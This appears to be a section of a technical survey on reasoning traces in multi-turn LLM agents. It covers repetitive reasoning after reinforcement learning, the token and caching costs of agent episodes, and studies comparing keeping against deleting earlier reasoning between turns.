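Reinforcement learning on multi-turn tasks can make a model's reasoning more uniform. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with as few as 500 million parameters on simple games and a simulated online shop. In one game, the model chose between two gambles with names such as "Teacher" and "Engineer". At first it reasoned in varied ways about what the names might imply, but later in training it gave the same reasoning each time. They called this the "Echo Trap". Training rewards a phrase that happened to precede a win, so the model uses it more, and the repetitive episodes that result become the material for the next round of training.

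The reasoning also became shorter. On Sokoban, the box-pushing game, the average trace shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 rounds of training. The reward came from the game, with a small penalty for badly formatted output and none for length. This doesn't fit well with the idea that rewards that ignore length lead to long reasoning. The model succeeded at Sokoban about as often without reasoning (20.7%) as with it (21.5%), so the reward may have done little to preserve the traces.

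A follow-up paper, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), showed that stock reasoning can be hard to spot. A model may word its reasoning differently on every attempt and still write much the same thing whatever the situation. The wording-based measures of repetition would miss much of this, so the researchers tested whether a trace could be matched to the situation that produced it. If 64 situations all lead to interchangeable reasoning, the match succeeds only one time in 64.

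They attribute this to what the model learns from each batch of attempts. If every attempt at one Sokoban board fails, or every attempt succeeds, the rewards don't show which reasoning was better. Training still pushes the model to keep its text varied and close to the original model's, regardless of the board. Over many updates, this moves the model towards text that would suit any board.

The researchers tested this by sorting the starting situations into four groups by how much the rewards varied between attempts, then training a separate model on each group. Success rates and the link between reasoning and situation both declined steadily as the rewards varied less. Training on situations with varied rewards also raised one 3-billion-parameter model's peak Sokoban success from 12.9% to 28.9%, but in some other combinations of task and training method it made no difference or lowered the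 result slightly.

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) supports the same general explanation. It changed the reward to penalise actions that reveal nothing new, which reduced both repeated actions and circular reasoning. Those experiments also used mainly small models.

### Telling the causes apart

An evaluator can often narrow down the cause of repeated reasoning in an agent's logs by changing one thing at a time. Raising the temperature should make verbatim loops rarer. If the agent keeps issuing a failed command because its wording is in the prompt, replacing the command with a description should help. If the same sentences appear in unrelated tasks, the model probably learned them as a template. Unnecessary reasoning on turn 1 can't come from copying or forgetting earlier turns, so it is probably a habit from training. If the agent stops repeating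 a plan when the harness returns its earlier reasoning, it was probably reconstructing reasoning it had lost, which is a separate cause from the five examined above.

Those five differ in how directly researchers have tested them.

| Proposed cause | Tasks | Test of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reward ignores length | Single maths questions | Correlation only: the researchers shortened finished traces but did not change the reward |
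| Self-reinforcing attention | Single questions | Correlation only |
| Avoidance of harder steps | Single questions and an artificial graph | Intervention in the graph task, correlation in real models |
| Failed command in the prompt | Multi-turn tool use and program repair | Intervention: changed the record of the failure |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | Multi-turn games and other tasks | Intervention: changed which situations the model trained on |

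The models in the intervention studies were much smaller than the agents people now use for long tasks. Among the open models, statement loops were rarer in larger models, and Gumaan found that the wording of a failed command also influenced larger models less. The large commercial models may therefore be less prone to both problems, but outside researchers can't check this without the raw traces, which the developers withhold.

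## What does an episode cost?

At the current list price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, a 100-turn episode with 1,000 tokens of reasoning per turn can cost from about $5 to $59, even if the agent writes the same text. The cost depends on whether earlier reasoning goes back into the prompt and on how much of its previous computation the server can reuse.

### The parts of the bill

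Providers charge by the token, and output tokens cost the most. Output includes the reasoning trace as well as the action, even when the provider hides the trace. Input costs less, and input that the server has recently processed and stored costs the least. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists these rates for Fable 5.2, per million tokens: $40 for output, $8 for ordinary input, $10 for new input that the server also stores, and $0.20 for stored input. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same rates for GPT-6.2 Astra, except that stored input costs $0.40.

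The bill for an episode adds these up over its turns:

bill = Σ_t [ p_out × (|r_t| + |a_t|) + p_new × n_t + p_read × m_t ]

|r_t| and |a_t| are the lengths of the trace and the action on turn t. n_t is the number of input tokens the server has to process, m_t is the number it can reuse, and each p is the price of that kind of token. (Running a whole benchmark multiplies the bill by the number of tasks and attempts.)

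### Why input grows with the square of the number of turns

Each prompt contains everything from the prompt before it, plus whatever the last turn added. If the opening prompt has S tokens and each turn adds d tokens, the prompt on turn t has S + (t − 1)d tokens. Over T turns, the model receives:

total input = T × S + d × T(T − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of T, because the text from turn 1 goes back to the model on every later turn.

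In an example episode of 100 turns, the opening prompt has 2,000 tokens, including the first observation. Each later observation has 300 tokens, each action 50 and each trace 1,000, so the model writes 105,000 tokens in total. Under Drop, each turn adds an action and an observation to the next prompt, so d is 350 and total input is 1,932,500 tokens. Under Keep, each turn also adds a trace, so d is 1,350 and total input is 6,882,500 tokens, or about 66 for every token the model writes.

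Doubling the episode to 200 turns doubles the output but almost quadruples total input under Keep, to 27.3 million tokens.

### How prefix caching works

A language model computes internal results called keys and values for each token, and uses them in attention when it processes later tokens. These results don't depend on later text, so if two prompts begin with the same 5,000 tokens, the results for those tokens are the same in both. With prefix caching, the server stores them when it processes the first prompt and reuses them for the second.

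The server can reuse stored computation only as far as the new prompt exactly matches the earlier one from the first token. Anthropic explains in its guide to Claude Code that a change anywhere in the prefix makes the server recompute everything after it. If one word near the start of a long prompt is edited, the server therefore has to recompute nearly the whole prompt.

An agent that only adds to its history suits this system well. On turn 3 of the mug game, the prompt is the whole turn-2 prompt followed by the agent's last reply and the game's latest observation. Drop also preserves the match, as long as the harness removes each trace before it appears in a prompt.

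The agent's last reply could also be reused, since the server computed its keys and values while the model was writing it. Under Keep, a server that stores them has to process only the opening prompt and 99 observations, or 31,700 of the 6,882,500 input tokens. Anthropic stores the prompt, and OpenAI places its automatic storage points at the end of user messages and tool results, so with both companies the reply counts as new input on the next turn. This raises new input under Keep to 135,650 tokens. Under Drop, new input is 36,650 tokens with either kind of server, because the stored keys and values for the action depended on a trace that has been removed.

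### The price of 100 turns

The following table shows the cost of the episode at Fable 5.2's rates with 1,000-token traces and with 200-token traces. Small differences in the sums are due to rounding.

| Trace length | Policy | Output | New input | Reused input | Total | Total without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Drop | $4.20 | $0.37 | $0.38 | $4.95 | $19.66 |
| 1,000 | Keep | $4.20 | $1.36 | $1.35 | $6.91 | $59.26 |
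| 200 | Drop | $1.00 | $0.37 | $0.38 | $1.75 | $16.46 |
| 200 | Keep | $1.00 | $0.56 | $0.57 | $2.14 | $24.38 |

Without caching, input makes up most of the bill, and Keep costs three times as much as Drop. With caching, at the longer trace length, output makes up 85% of the Drop bill and 61% of the Keep bill, and Keep costs 40% more than Drop. On GPT-6.2 Astra, where reused input costs twice as much, the totals for the longer traces are $5.32 under Drop and $8.26 under Keep.

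Shortening the traces from 1,000 tokens to 200 cuts the cached bill by 65% under Drop and 69% under Keep. The saving is slightly larger under Keep because each trace adds to the bill again on every later turn. The trace from turn 1 costs 4 cents to write, and returning it on the 99 later turns adds about 3 cents.

With caching, the cost of reused input still grows with the square of the number of turns, but this input is billed at a fortieth of the ordinary rate. With 1,000-token traces under Keep, reused input costs more than output after about 310 turns on Fable 5.2 and about 155 turns on GPT-6.2 Astra.

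These comparisons can change with each price list. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than its predecessor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The price of reused input has fallen more. It was $1 per million tokens for the earlier Claude Fable 5, five times the current rate. At that model's prices, Keep would cost 80% more than Drop instead of 40% more.

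### When the server can't reuse the prompt

The cached totals assume that the server finds the stored prompt on every turn, which gives a hit rate of 98% (the share of input tokens read from the cache). OpenAI gives an example of a well-designed agent with a hit rate above 90%. If the hit rate in the worked example fell to 90%, and the server stored the other 10% again at full price, the Keep bill would rise from $6.91 to $12.32.

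Some misses happen because the stored prompt expires. Anthropic keeps a stored prompt for five minutes by default and restarts the clock each time a request uses it. The clock runs from the start of a request, so a response that takes four minutes to write leaves about one minute for the tool to run and the next request to begin. Long reasoning therefore leaves less time to reuse the prompt at the lower price.

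If the agent runs a slow test suite before turn 100 and the stored prompt expires, that turn's input costs $1.36 under Keep instead of $0.04. Anthropic can also store prompts for an hour at a higher rate. This would add $0.81 to the whole episode, so it would save money even if it prevented only this one miss. OpenAI stores prompts for at least 30 minutes by default for its recent models.

Agents can also miss out on discounts for work that isn't urgent. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a 50% discount on requests that developers submit in batches and collect later, which suits a fixed list of questions. The discount doesn't apply to the company's hosted agent sessions, because each turn has to wait for the one before it.

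### Counting operations instead of dollars

A price list shows what a provider charges, which may differ from the computing an episode requires. The difference matters to anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware. Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Think or Remember*, count the arithmetic operations directly:

C = cN + βQ

N is the number of tokens the server processes, counting a token again each time the server reprocesses it. Q is the number of pairs made up of a processed token and a token it attends to. A token at position 20,000 adds 1 to N and 20,000 to Q. The constants c and β are the numbers of operations per token and per pair, which depend on the model's architecture. For Qwen3-8B, c is 13.9 billion and β is about 590,000.

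A reused token adds nothing to N, but every later token still adds to Q by attending to it. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* describes the same mechanism, in which new tokens attend to the stored keys of old ones. Keeping a token in context therefore takes little compute for each later token, but that compute recurs until the episode ends.

The ratio of the two constants is:

P* = c/β

P* is the context length at which a token's attention to earlier text takes as much compute as the rest of its processing. Beyond P*, attention takes most of the compute. P* is about 24,000 tokens for Qwen3-8B. It is about 124,000 for Qwen3.6-27B, in which only 16 of the 64 layers use full attention, and it would be about 30,000 if all 64 did.

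The model's token, pair and cache counts matched those of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on all 648 requests that Wisznia and colleagues checked. But the counts don't translate directly into time. When the researchers timed Qwen3-8B on one request at a time, they extrapolated beyond the lengths they tested and found that looking back would take as long as the rest of the work at a context length of about 137,500 tokens. When the server handled 16 requests together, the two took equal time at only 1,320 tokens.

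### When is a trace worth keeping?

Wisznia and colleagues compare Keep and Drop on a single call. An agent has 16,000 tokens of stored history and writes a 2,000-token trace followed by a 100-token action. On the next turn it receives 500 new tokens and writes 100 more. If the server reuses text the model generated, Keep processes 600 tokens on that turn and Drop processes 700, because removing the trace forces the server to process the action again. Keep costs 13% less. If the server reuses only prompts, Keep has to process the trace and the action again, for a total of 2,700 tokens, and costs nearly four times as much as Drop.

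With full reuse, Keep starts out cheaper, but every later token has to look back at the trace. Let H be the length of the history before the trace, r the length of the trace and a the length of the answer after it, all in tokens. The two policies cost the same after L* further tokens:

L* = (a/r) × (P* + H + (a + 1)/2)

Keeping the trace is cheaper if the rest of the episode is shorter than L*, which depends most on the length of the answer. On Qwen3.6-27B with 20,000 tokens of history, L* is about 500 tokens for a 2,000-token trace before a 7-token answer. It is about 290,000 tokens for the same trace before a 4,000-token command, because dropping the trace would make the server process the long command again. If the server reuses only prompts, it has to process the command again in either case, so dropping the trace is always cheaper if the text is otherwise the same.

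In the 100-turn example, the first trace has 1,000 tokens and the action has 50. L* on Qwen3.6-27B is about 6,300 tokens, which is less than five turns, and 99 turns remain. With full reuse, the same formula for C gives a whole-episode cost 29% higher under Keep than under Drop. If the server reuses only prompts, the cost is 128% higher. On cost alone, keeping traces is a poor choice for agents that issue short commands over many turns.

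This calculation assumes that the agent writes the same text under both policies. An agent that loses its plan may write it again, so Wisznia and colleagues also compare keeping a token with generating it a second time. Generating text uses the hardware less efficiently than reading it, so they apply a premium, w, to the c part of each generated token's cost. With full reuse, keeping a token that the agent would otherwise rewrite once is cheaper for the next w × P* tokens. On Qwen3.6-27B this is 124,000 tokens with no premium (w = 1) and about 620,000 with w = 5, the ratio of output to input prices on both companies' lists. If the server reuses only prompts, the figure is (w − 1) × P*, which is zero with no premium.

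### The same recordings under three cache rules

Wisznia and colleagues recorded Qwen3-8B on ScienceWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out school science experiments, to see how much the server affects cost. They ran each episode for five calls, then continued it twice from that point, once under Keep and once under Drop, up to a limit of 30 calls. They then calculated the cost of the resulting 103 pairs of recordings under different assumptions about the server.

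Drop cost 1.74 times as much as Keep when the server reused both prompts and generated text, 1.02 times as much when it reused only prompts, and 0.34 times as much when it reused nothing. All three comparisons used the same recordings, so the cache rule alone reversed the ranking. The vLLM server in these runs reuses generated text, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's billing rules are closer to reusing only prompts. A finding that Drop is more expensive on a study's own server may therefore not hold for bills from either company.

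The figure of 1.74 could suggest that deleting traces makes the server do much more repeated work, but most of the gap has another cause. Changing the policy has a mechanical effect, which is the change in cost if the agent writes exactly the same text, and a behavioural effect, which arises because the agent writes different text:

ΔC = ΔM + ΔB

To calculate the mechanical part of the cost difference, the researchers worked out what the text recorded under Keep would have cost under Drop. With full reuse, Keep was only 1.5% cheaper on the same text. Nearly all of the difference, 73.3% of Keep's cost, came from the Drop agents' different and longer output. When the server reused only prompts, the two effects almost cancelled out. Keep cost 40.5% more on the same text but saved 42.8% because its agents wrote less.

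The split between mechanical cost and behavioural saving depends on which recording the researchers start from. If they use the text from the Drop runs, Keep costs 14% more mechanically with full reuse, and the behavioural saving grows to match, so the total is the same either way. On three other Qwen models, keeping the traces raised the cost of the same text by 4.6% to 38.6% with full reuse.

Cost is also only half of the comparison. In live runs on a question-answering benchmark, Drop reduced the number of fully correct answers.

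### A window that costs more than keeping everything

A harness can also keep only the most recent traces, which can cost more than either Keep or Drop. If the window holds five traces, the prompt on turn 12 contains the traces from turns 7 to 11, and the prompt on turn 13 contains those from turns 8 to 12. Removing the turn 7 trace changes the middle of the history, so the server must reprocess everything after that point, including five full traces. The same happens on every later turn.

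Wisznia and colleagues measured the cost of an episode on 132 ScienceWorld recordings of Qwen3.7-Plus. They kept every word the agent wrote fixed and changed only which reasoning traces stayed in the prompt. Costs are relative to keeping every trace.

| Policy | Tokens sent in prompts | Cost with full reuse | Cost with no reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Drop each trace at once | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
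| Keep the latest trace | 0.98 | 1.86 | 0.95 |
| Keep the latest five traces | 0.98 | 4.54 | 0.96 |
| Clear all traces every five calls | 0.98 | 1.60 | 0.95 |

The five-trace window sent slightly fewer tokens but cost about four and a half times as much. This ratio barely depended on the model's architecture, staying between 3.97 and 4.56 across a very wide range of values of P* and with w between 1 and 5. Reusing only prompts gave almost the same ratio, 4.42. Clearing the traces in batches reduces the extra cost because the server rebuilds its stored work less often.

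At Fable 5.2's list price, the 100-turn example would cost $11.31 with a five-trace window, compared with $6.91 for Keep and $4.95 for Drop, if the server can reuse the prompt up to the first change. The window's cost relative to Keep is lower here than in the replays, partly because every policy's total includes the same $4.20 for output. The window sends 65% fewer input tokens than Keep, so a developer who counted only tokens would wrongly expect it to save money.

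Shortening the environment's earlier messages on every call has the same drawback. It raised the cost of ScienceWorld episodes under Keep by 353% with full reuse, mostly through reprocessing. OpenAI advises developers to append new messages and leave earlier turns unchanged. Replacing a long history with a summary also resets the cache, but a single reset can save money overall if the new prompt is much shorter and many turns remain.

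### Cheap tokens and expensive episodes

Models differ in how many tokens they need for the same work, so a low price per token does not guarantee a low total cost. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared models on a small set of knowledge questions, maths problems and logic puzzles, using prices from July 2025. Models with openly released weights generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and some cost more per question despite their lower prices. Open models also differed from each other, so the gap was not inherent to them. On one competition problem about apple trees, DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. Those models are now old, and the test used single questions rather than multi-turn episodes.

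In Cheng and colleagues' figures for agents on AppWorld, GLM-5.3 wrote about 17 times as many reasoning tokens per episode as GPT-5.5 at medium effort. Its reasoning would therefore cost less only if its output price were less than about a seventeenth of GPT-5.5's.

Token counts for the same text vary between models. Claude models from Opus 4.7 onward divide text differently from earlier ones, and Anthropic says this may produce up to 35% more tokens. Reading the same file can therefore cost different amounts on two Claude models with the same listed price.

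In a multi-turn task, extra reasoning also raises the input cost if the harness keeps it. Artificial Analysis' *프롬프트 캐싱*, a Korean-language comparison of providers' caching prices, lists two sets of rates for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The lower set is $2 per million tokens for new input and $10 for output, a quarter of Fable 5.2's ordinary rates, but reused input costs $0.20, the same as on Fable 5.2. Suppose a model at these prices wrote 3,000 tokens of reasoning per turn in the 100-turn example, while Fable 5.2 wrote 1,000. Under Drop, the cheaper model would cost $3.50 and Fable 5.2 $4.95. Under Keep, the cheaper model would cost $7.01, slightly more than Fable 5.2 at $6.91.

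## Should earlier reasoning be kept or deleted between turns?

If the agent writes the same text either way, keeping earlier reasoning can cost slightly less than deleting it or a good deal more, depending on the model and the server. The main reason to keep it is therefore that the agent may succeed more often or write less, which depends on the model and the task. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) deleted earlier reasoning traces from the tool-use sessions of eight models. One model's success rate fell by 51.3 percentage points, another's rose by 3.9, and five changed by about three points or less.

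### Two opposite predictions

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives the usual argument for Keep. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the context, the constraints and its partial conclusions again on every turn. MiniMax expects small errors in these reconstructions to accumulate, so that the agent drifts from its plan and becomes worse at correcting itself.

The argument for Drop is that models tend to copy text from their prompts. Suppose the agent in the mug game has written three times that it must wash the mug in the sink, and then finds that the tap is dry. If all three statements are still in the prompt, it may go back to the sink.

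If the argument for Keep is right, agents under Drop should write longer traces or fail more often. If copying is the bigger problem, agents under Keep should repeat themselves more, and deleting earlier reasoning should help them.

Agents can repeat themselves whether earlier reasoning is kept or deleted. Wisznia and colleagues give excerpts from Qwen3.7-Plus attempting a ScienceWorld task about changing a substance's state of matter. Under Keep, the agent wrote an identical 371-token block on calls 60 and 66, including the sentence "Let's try move cup to sewer first." Under Drop, it restated its plan in new words on two consecutive calls, using 232 tokens and then 617. Two excerpts can't show which pattern is more common. Across 159 pairs of runs with this model, the agents solved the task 91 times under Keep and 87 times under Drop, a difference that could easily be chance. They used 19%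 more calls under Keep.

### What providers do with earlier reasoning

Many developers use their provider's default instead of choosing between Keep and Drop. Wisznia and colleagues took the rules for OpenAI, Anthropic and Qwen from the companies' documentation as of 12 October 2026. Li and colleagues summarise the rules for DeepSeek and Google's Gemini.

| Model | Default for reasoning from before the user's latest message |
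|---|---|
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | Removed |
| GPT-5.6 | Kept where available and compatible, with a setting to remove it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Removed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | Kept, and billed as input |
| Qwen3.6 | Removed, with a setting to keep it |
| Gemini | Accepted in encrypted form but not checked; Google warns of worse results without it |
| DeepSeek | The API ignores it, and DeepSeek advises developers to discard it |

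These rules go out of date quickly. Li and colleagues list Anthropic as a company that removes old reasoning, but this is no longer true of its newer models. The DeepSeek row also has an exception, since DeepSeek-v4-Flash keeps earlier reasoning when it is calling tools, according to Chen and colleagues.

The table covers only reasoning from before the user's latest message. Reasoning from the current chain of tool calls normally stays in the prompt, even on older models, and some providers reject a request that leaves it out.

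Earlier reasoning can also be dropped when a developer uses a routing service, which passes requests to different providers. OpenAI, for example, encrypts its reasoning traces and ties them to the company that issued them. If the service moves a session to another provider, the new provider receives the actions and their results but none of the reasoning.

### Rerunning episodes from the same point

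The ScienceWorld reruns that Wisznia and colleagues used to compare costs also show whether the agents succeeded. They ran five open models on that game and four of them on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. In their version of HotpotQA, the agent sees a numbered list of paragraphs with the titles hidden, opens the ones it wants to read and submits an answer, using at most 12 calls. The two runs in each pair share their first two calls, compared with five on ScienceWorld. Drop removes every earlier trace, including those about the current task.

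| Task | Model | Pairs of runs | Full marks under Keep | Full marks under Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | Qwen3-4B | 126 | 17 | 18 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen3-8B | 103 | 16 | 12 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 119 | 19 | 18 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen3-32B | 52 | 7 | 7 |
| ScienceWorld | gpt-oss-20b | 88 | 3 | 20 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | 122 | 47 | 30 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B | 165 | 64 | 42 |
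| HotpotQA | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88 | 39 | 19 |
| HotpotQA | gpt-oss-20b | 195 | 41 | 23 |

On ScienceWorld, deletion made no clear difference to the success of the four Qwen3 models. The largest gap was four runs out of 103, which means little because rerunning Keep from the same points changed the number of full marks by one to three. But with full reuse, the Drop runs cost 1.18 to 1.94 times as much as the Keep runs, largely because the agents wrote more. This fits the argument for Keep if an agent can recover its plan but has to write it out again.

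On HotpotQA, all four models scored lower under Drop, by 9 to 23 percentage points. In a second collection of runs, Qwen3-8B lost 11.0 points, compared with 13.3 in the first. The Drop runs cost 8% to 30% less, although the uncertainty ranges included equal cost, so the agents do not seem to have redone the deleted reasoning. The paragraphs they had opened were still in the prompt, but their conclusions about those paragraphs were gone, and they probably answered from less reasoning.

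gpt-oss-20b showed the opposite pattern on ScienceWorld, with 20 full marks under Drop and only 3 under Keep. The model's official prompt format removes reasoning from completed turns, so the researchers had to write their own format to keep it. The model may have done badly under Keep because this format was unfamiliar, rather than because it copied its old reasoning.

Formatting can have a large effect. When Wisznia and colleagues removed earlier traces from Qwen3-8B's prompts, they normally left empty markers in their place. Removing the markers as well raised the median cost of Drop from 1.43 to 7.31 times that of Keep. But an unfamiliar format can't be the whole explanation for gpt-oss-20b, because the same custom format came with better results under Keep on HotpotQA.

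The researchers also tested whether the content of the kept text matters. In 111 ScienceWorld runs with Qwen3-8B, they replaced each earlier trace with irrelevant text of the same length from a pool of recorded traces. Six runs earned full marks, compared with 14 under each of Keep and Drop, and the median cost was more than five times that of Keep. Qwen3-4B also did worst with the substituted text, earning 7 full marks in 116 runs, compared with 11 under Keep and 15 under Drop.

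Keeping only the beginning of each trace gave mixed results. Qwen3-8B got 20 full marks whether the researchers kept the first 10, 40 or 150 tokens, which was better than keeping or deleting the whole trace. Qwen3-4B got 9, 16 and 11 at those lengths, with no obvious pattern.

### Several requests in one session

Li and colleagues used the multi-turn part of BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call tools correctly. In each of these 794 tasks, the user makes two to eight successive requests, each of which may require several tool calls. Five models ran all the tasks and three ran 200 of them. An automatic checker judged the results without information about which policy the model had run under.

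Eight models each ran under three conditions: with every reasoning trace kept, with the traces from all earlier requests deleted, and with only the traces from the first 40% of requests deleted. The traces for the current request always stayed. Three random seeds per model and condition gave 72 sets of results.

In the following table, a session counts as having a repeated call if the model issued an identical call at least twice.

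| Model | Success, traces kept | Success, earlier traces deleted | Success, first 40% deleted | Sessions with a repeated call, kept | Sessions with a repeated call, earlier traces deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% | 14.7% | 18.5% | 26.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 15.0% | 7.8% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% | 23.8% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% | 15.4% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
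| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% | 36.2% | 44.4% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% | 35.4% | 37.1% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% | 39.2% | 34.3% | 35.7% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% | 3.1% | 16.8% | 22.7% |

Neither a model's size nor its family predicts how it responds. The results for the three 32-billion-parameter models ranged from a loss of 51.3 points to a gain of 0.2. Within the GLM-Z1 family, the 9B model lost 16.5 points and the 32B model lost only 1.3. R1-Distill-14B gained the most, but it could barely do the tasks under any policy.

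The success rate also doesn't show changes in behaviour. In one task, Qwen3-8B finished in 6 calls when it could see its earlier reasoning, but needed 410 when that reasoning was deleted. A checker that tests only the result would score the two sessions the same. Li and colleagues describe the extra calls as the model re-deriving its deleted plan. This is the most extreme case they give, and in another session the model made only one extra call.

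When Li and colleagues deleted the reasoning traces from the first 40% of requests, R1-Distill-14B went into action loops. The share of its sessions with a repeated call rose from 16.8% to 66.4%, and in one session it listed the contents of the same directory 418 times. Deleting all the earlier traces raised the share to only 22.7%. A history with reasoning in only some turns may cause more loops in this model than a history with none.

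Baichuan-M2-32B and GLM-Z1-9B mostly failed without looping. In one task, Baichuan-M2-32B made four calls and reached the correct result when its earlier reasoning was kept. When that reasoning was deleted, it changed directory once and stopped, a failure that an evaluator looking only for loops would miss.

Li and colleagues conclude that old traces act less as a store of facts than as a structure that keeps the model on track. Their main evidence is that Qwen3-32B scored between 53.0% and 56.5% on 200 tasks whether they deleted none, some or all of its earlier reasoning. If the traces held needed facts, they argue, deleting more of them should do more harm. But Qwen3-32B scored about as well without its traces, so it can't show what traces do for a model that depends on them. The results for Baichuan-M2-32B fit better with the view that traces store needed facts, because its score fell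 by 37.1 points when the first 40% of its traces were deleted and by 51.3 points when all the earlier ones were.

*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar comparison on BFCL and reports a different result for Qwen3-8B. Keeping earlier reasoning improved the multi-turn scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by about 3% to 5%. Li and colleagues found that deleting it raised Qwen3-8B's score by half a point, with an uncertainty range that rules out a loss of much more than two points.

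An effect of this size is hard to separate from the effects of other test details. Liu and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could shift multi-turn scores by up to about 3%. Presenting the history as separate messages instead of one long user message raised scores by another 6% to 8%. Adding a few instructions to the system prompt improved Qwen3-4B about as much as reinforcement learning typically does.

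### Models that learned with their reasoning in view

Some of the clearest gains from keeping earlier reasoning come from models trained to work that way. *DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to solve problems by alternating between reasoning and running code, and compared a version that carried its reasoning forward with one that carried forward only the code's output. Keeping the reasoning helped on all seven benchmarks, most of them sets of maths problems. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 30.0%, or about one more problem out of 30. On MATH500, an easier set, the relative improvement was 3.2%.

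MiniMax reports consistent gains from keeping traces in its M2 model, especially in long web searches and software engineering, but gives no figures.

He and colleagues credit the improvement to the model not having to reconstruct its context from the tools' output. The model's training is an equally plausible explanation. During reinforcement learning, each example contained the problem and a complete record of the earlier steps, including the reasoning, and the model had to produce the next step. MiniMax also trained M2 on sequences that mix reasoning with actions. A model that has always seen its earlier reasoning may do worse without it partly because it has had no practice with prompts that leave it out.

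To separate these explanations, one could train two copies of the same model, one under Keep and one under Drop, and test each under both policies. If the information in the traces explains the result, the copy trained under Drop should still improve when it can see its earlier reasoning. If familiarity explains it, each copy should do best under the policy it trained with. He and colleagues tested only a model trained with its reasoning in view.

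### Conversations run as tool calls

Chen and colleagues compared an ordinary exchange of messages under Drop with Tool-Mediated Interaction, their tool-call format for dialogue, which keeps earlier reasoning in the prompt.

The average number of reasoning tokens per decision fell by between 42.0% and 81.5% across the two models and four kinds of dialogue. Qwen3.8-Flash's average in price negotiations fell from 350 tokens to 140, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's in charity appeals fell from 493 to 91. Total reasoning tokens per dialogue also fell, even where the agents took slightly more turns. The agents reused fewer phrases from their earlier reasoning traces.

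Qwen's results also improved. In price negotiations, its average margin as the buyer rose from 0.51 to 0.73, where 0 means the agreed price fell halfway between the two sides' targets and 1 means the buyer got its target price. In the social-interaction tests, Qwen ended the conversation itself in 77.9% of episodes, up from 52.4%, and the share of episodes that reached the turn limit fell from 24.0% to 3.1%.

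The control condition suggests that the improvement came from something other than the retained reasoning. Chen and colleagues ran 2,613 more episodes in which Qwen kept its earlier traces in ordinary messages. They couldn't do the same with DeepSeek, which keeps earlier reasoning only when it calls tools.

| Qwen3.8-Flash | Messages, traces dropped | Messages, traces kept | Tool calls, traces kept |
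|---|---|---|---|
| Social goal score | 8.19 | 8.01 | 8.66 |
| Emotional support (0 to 4) | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.90 |
| Average donation (out of $2) | $0.68 | $0.67 | $0.76 |
| Buyer's margin | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

Keeping the traces in ordinary messages improved performance only in the negotiations. Keeping them shortened the reasoning in the social and emotional-support dialogues but lengthened it in the negotiations and charity appeals. The tool-call format used 35.0% to 62.2% fewer reasoning tokens than ordinary messages with the traces kept. Agents reused fewer phrases when the traces stayed in ordinary messages, as expected if they were reconstructing lost reasoning when the traces were deleted.

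Most of the saving must therefore come from something else about the tool-call format. Perhaps models learn in training to think briefly between tool calls and at more length before replying to a person. The instructions also differed slightly, since those for the tool-call format required exactly one call per response. Comparing only the opening messages would help, because neither format has earlier reasoning to show at that point. The other party in every dialogue was a language model, and people may react differently when agents change their behavior, for example by leaving the dialogue sooner.

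### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers deleted. On BFCL, Li and colleagues deleted reasoning about requests the model had already dealt with, while on HotpotQA, Wisznia and colleagues deleted reasoning about a question the agent was still trying to answer. Deletion did not lower Qwen3-8B's score on BFCL, but it lowered the model's score on HotpotQA by 13.3 points.

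The Qwen3 results on ScienceWorld show that deleting reasoning about the current task is not always harmful. In that game, the outcome of each command stays in the prompt, so the agent can see much of its situation there. On HotpotQA, the remaining prompt shows which paragraphs the agent has read, but not what it concluded from them.

Reasoning about finished tasks seems to matter less. Wisznia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B chains of ScienceWorld tasks and either cleared the history before each task or carried it over. On 96 new tasks later in the chains, agents with a cleared history solved 30 under Keep and 26 under Drop, while agents with the old history solved 17 and 13. Agents with the old history solved 13 fewer tasks under either policy, so the harm came from something other than the old traces, perhaps the leftover commands and game text.

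The format a model trained on probably explains some of the differences between models. Qwen3.6 by default removes the same traces that Li and colleagues deleted. If the older Qwen3 models worked in a similar way, deletion gave them their usual prompts, which would explain why they coped. Baichuan-M2-32B fell from 51.8% to 0.5%, which looks more like the result of a prompt format it can't work with than of losing a few earlier conclusions. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, so it is a guess.

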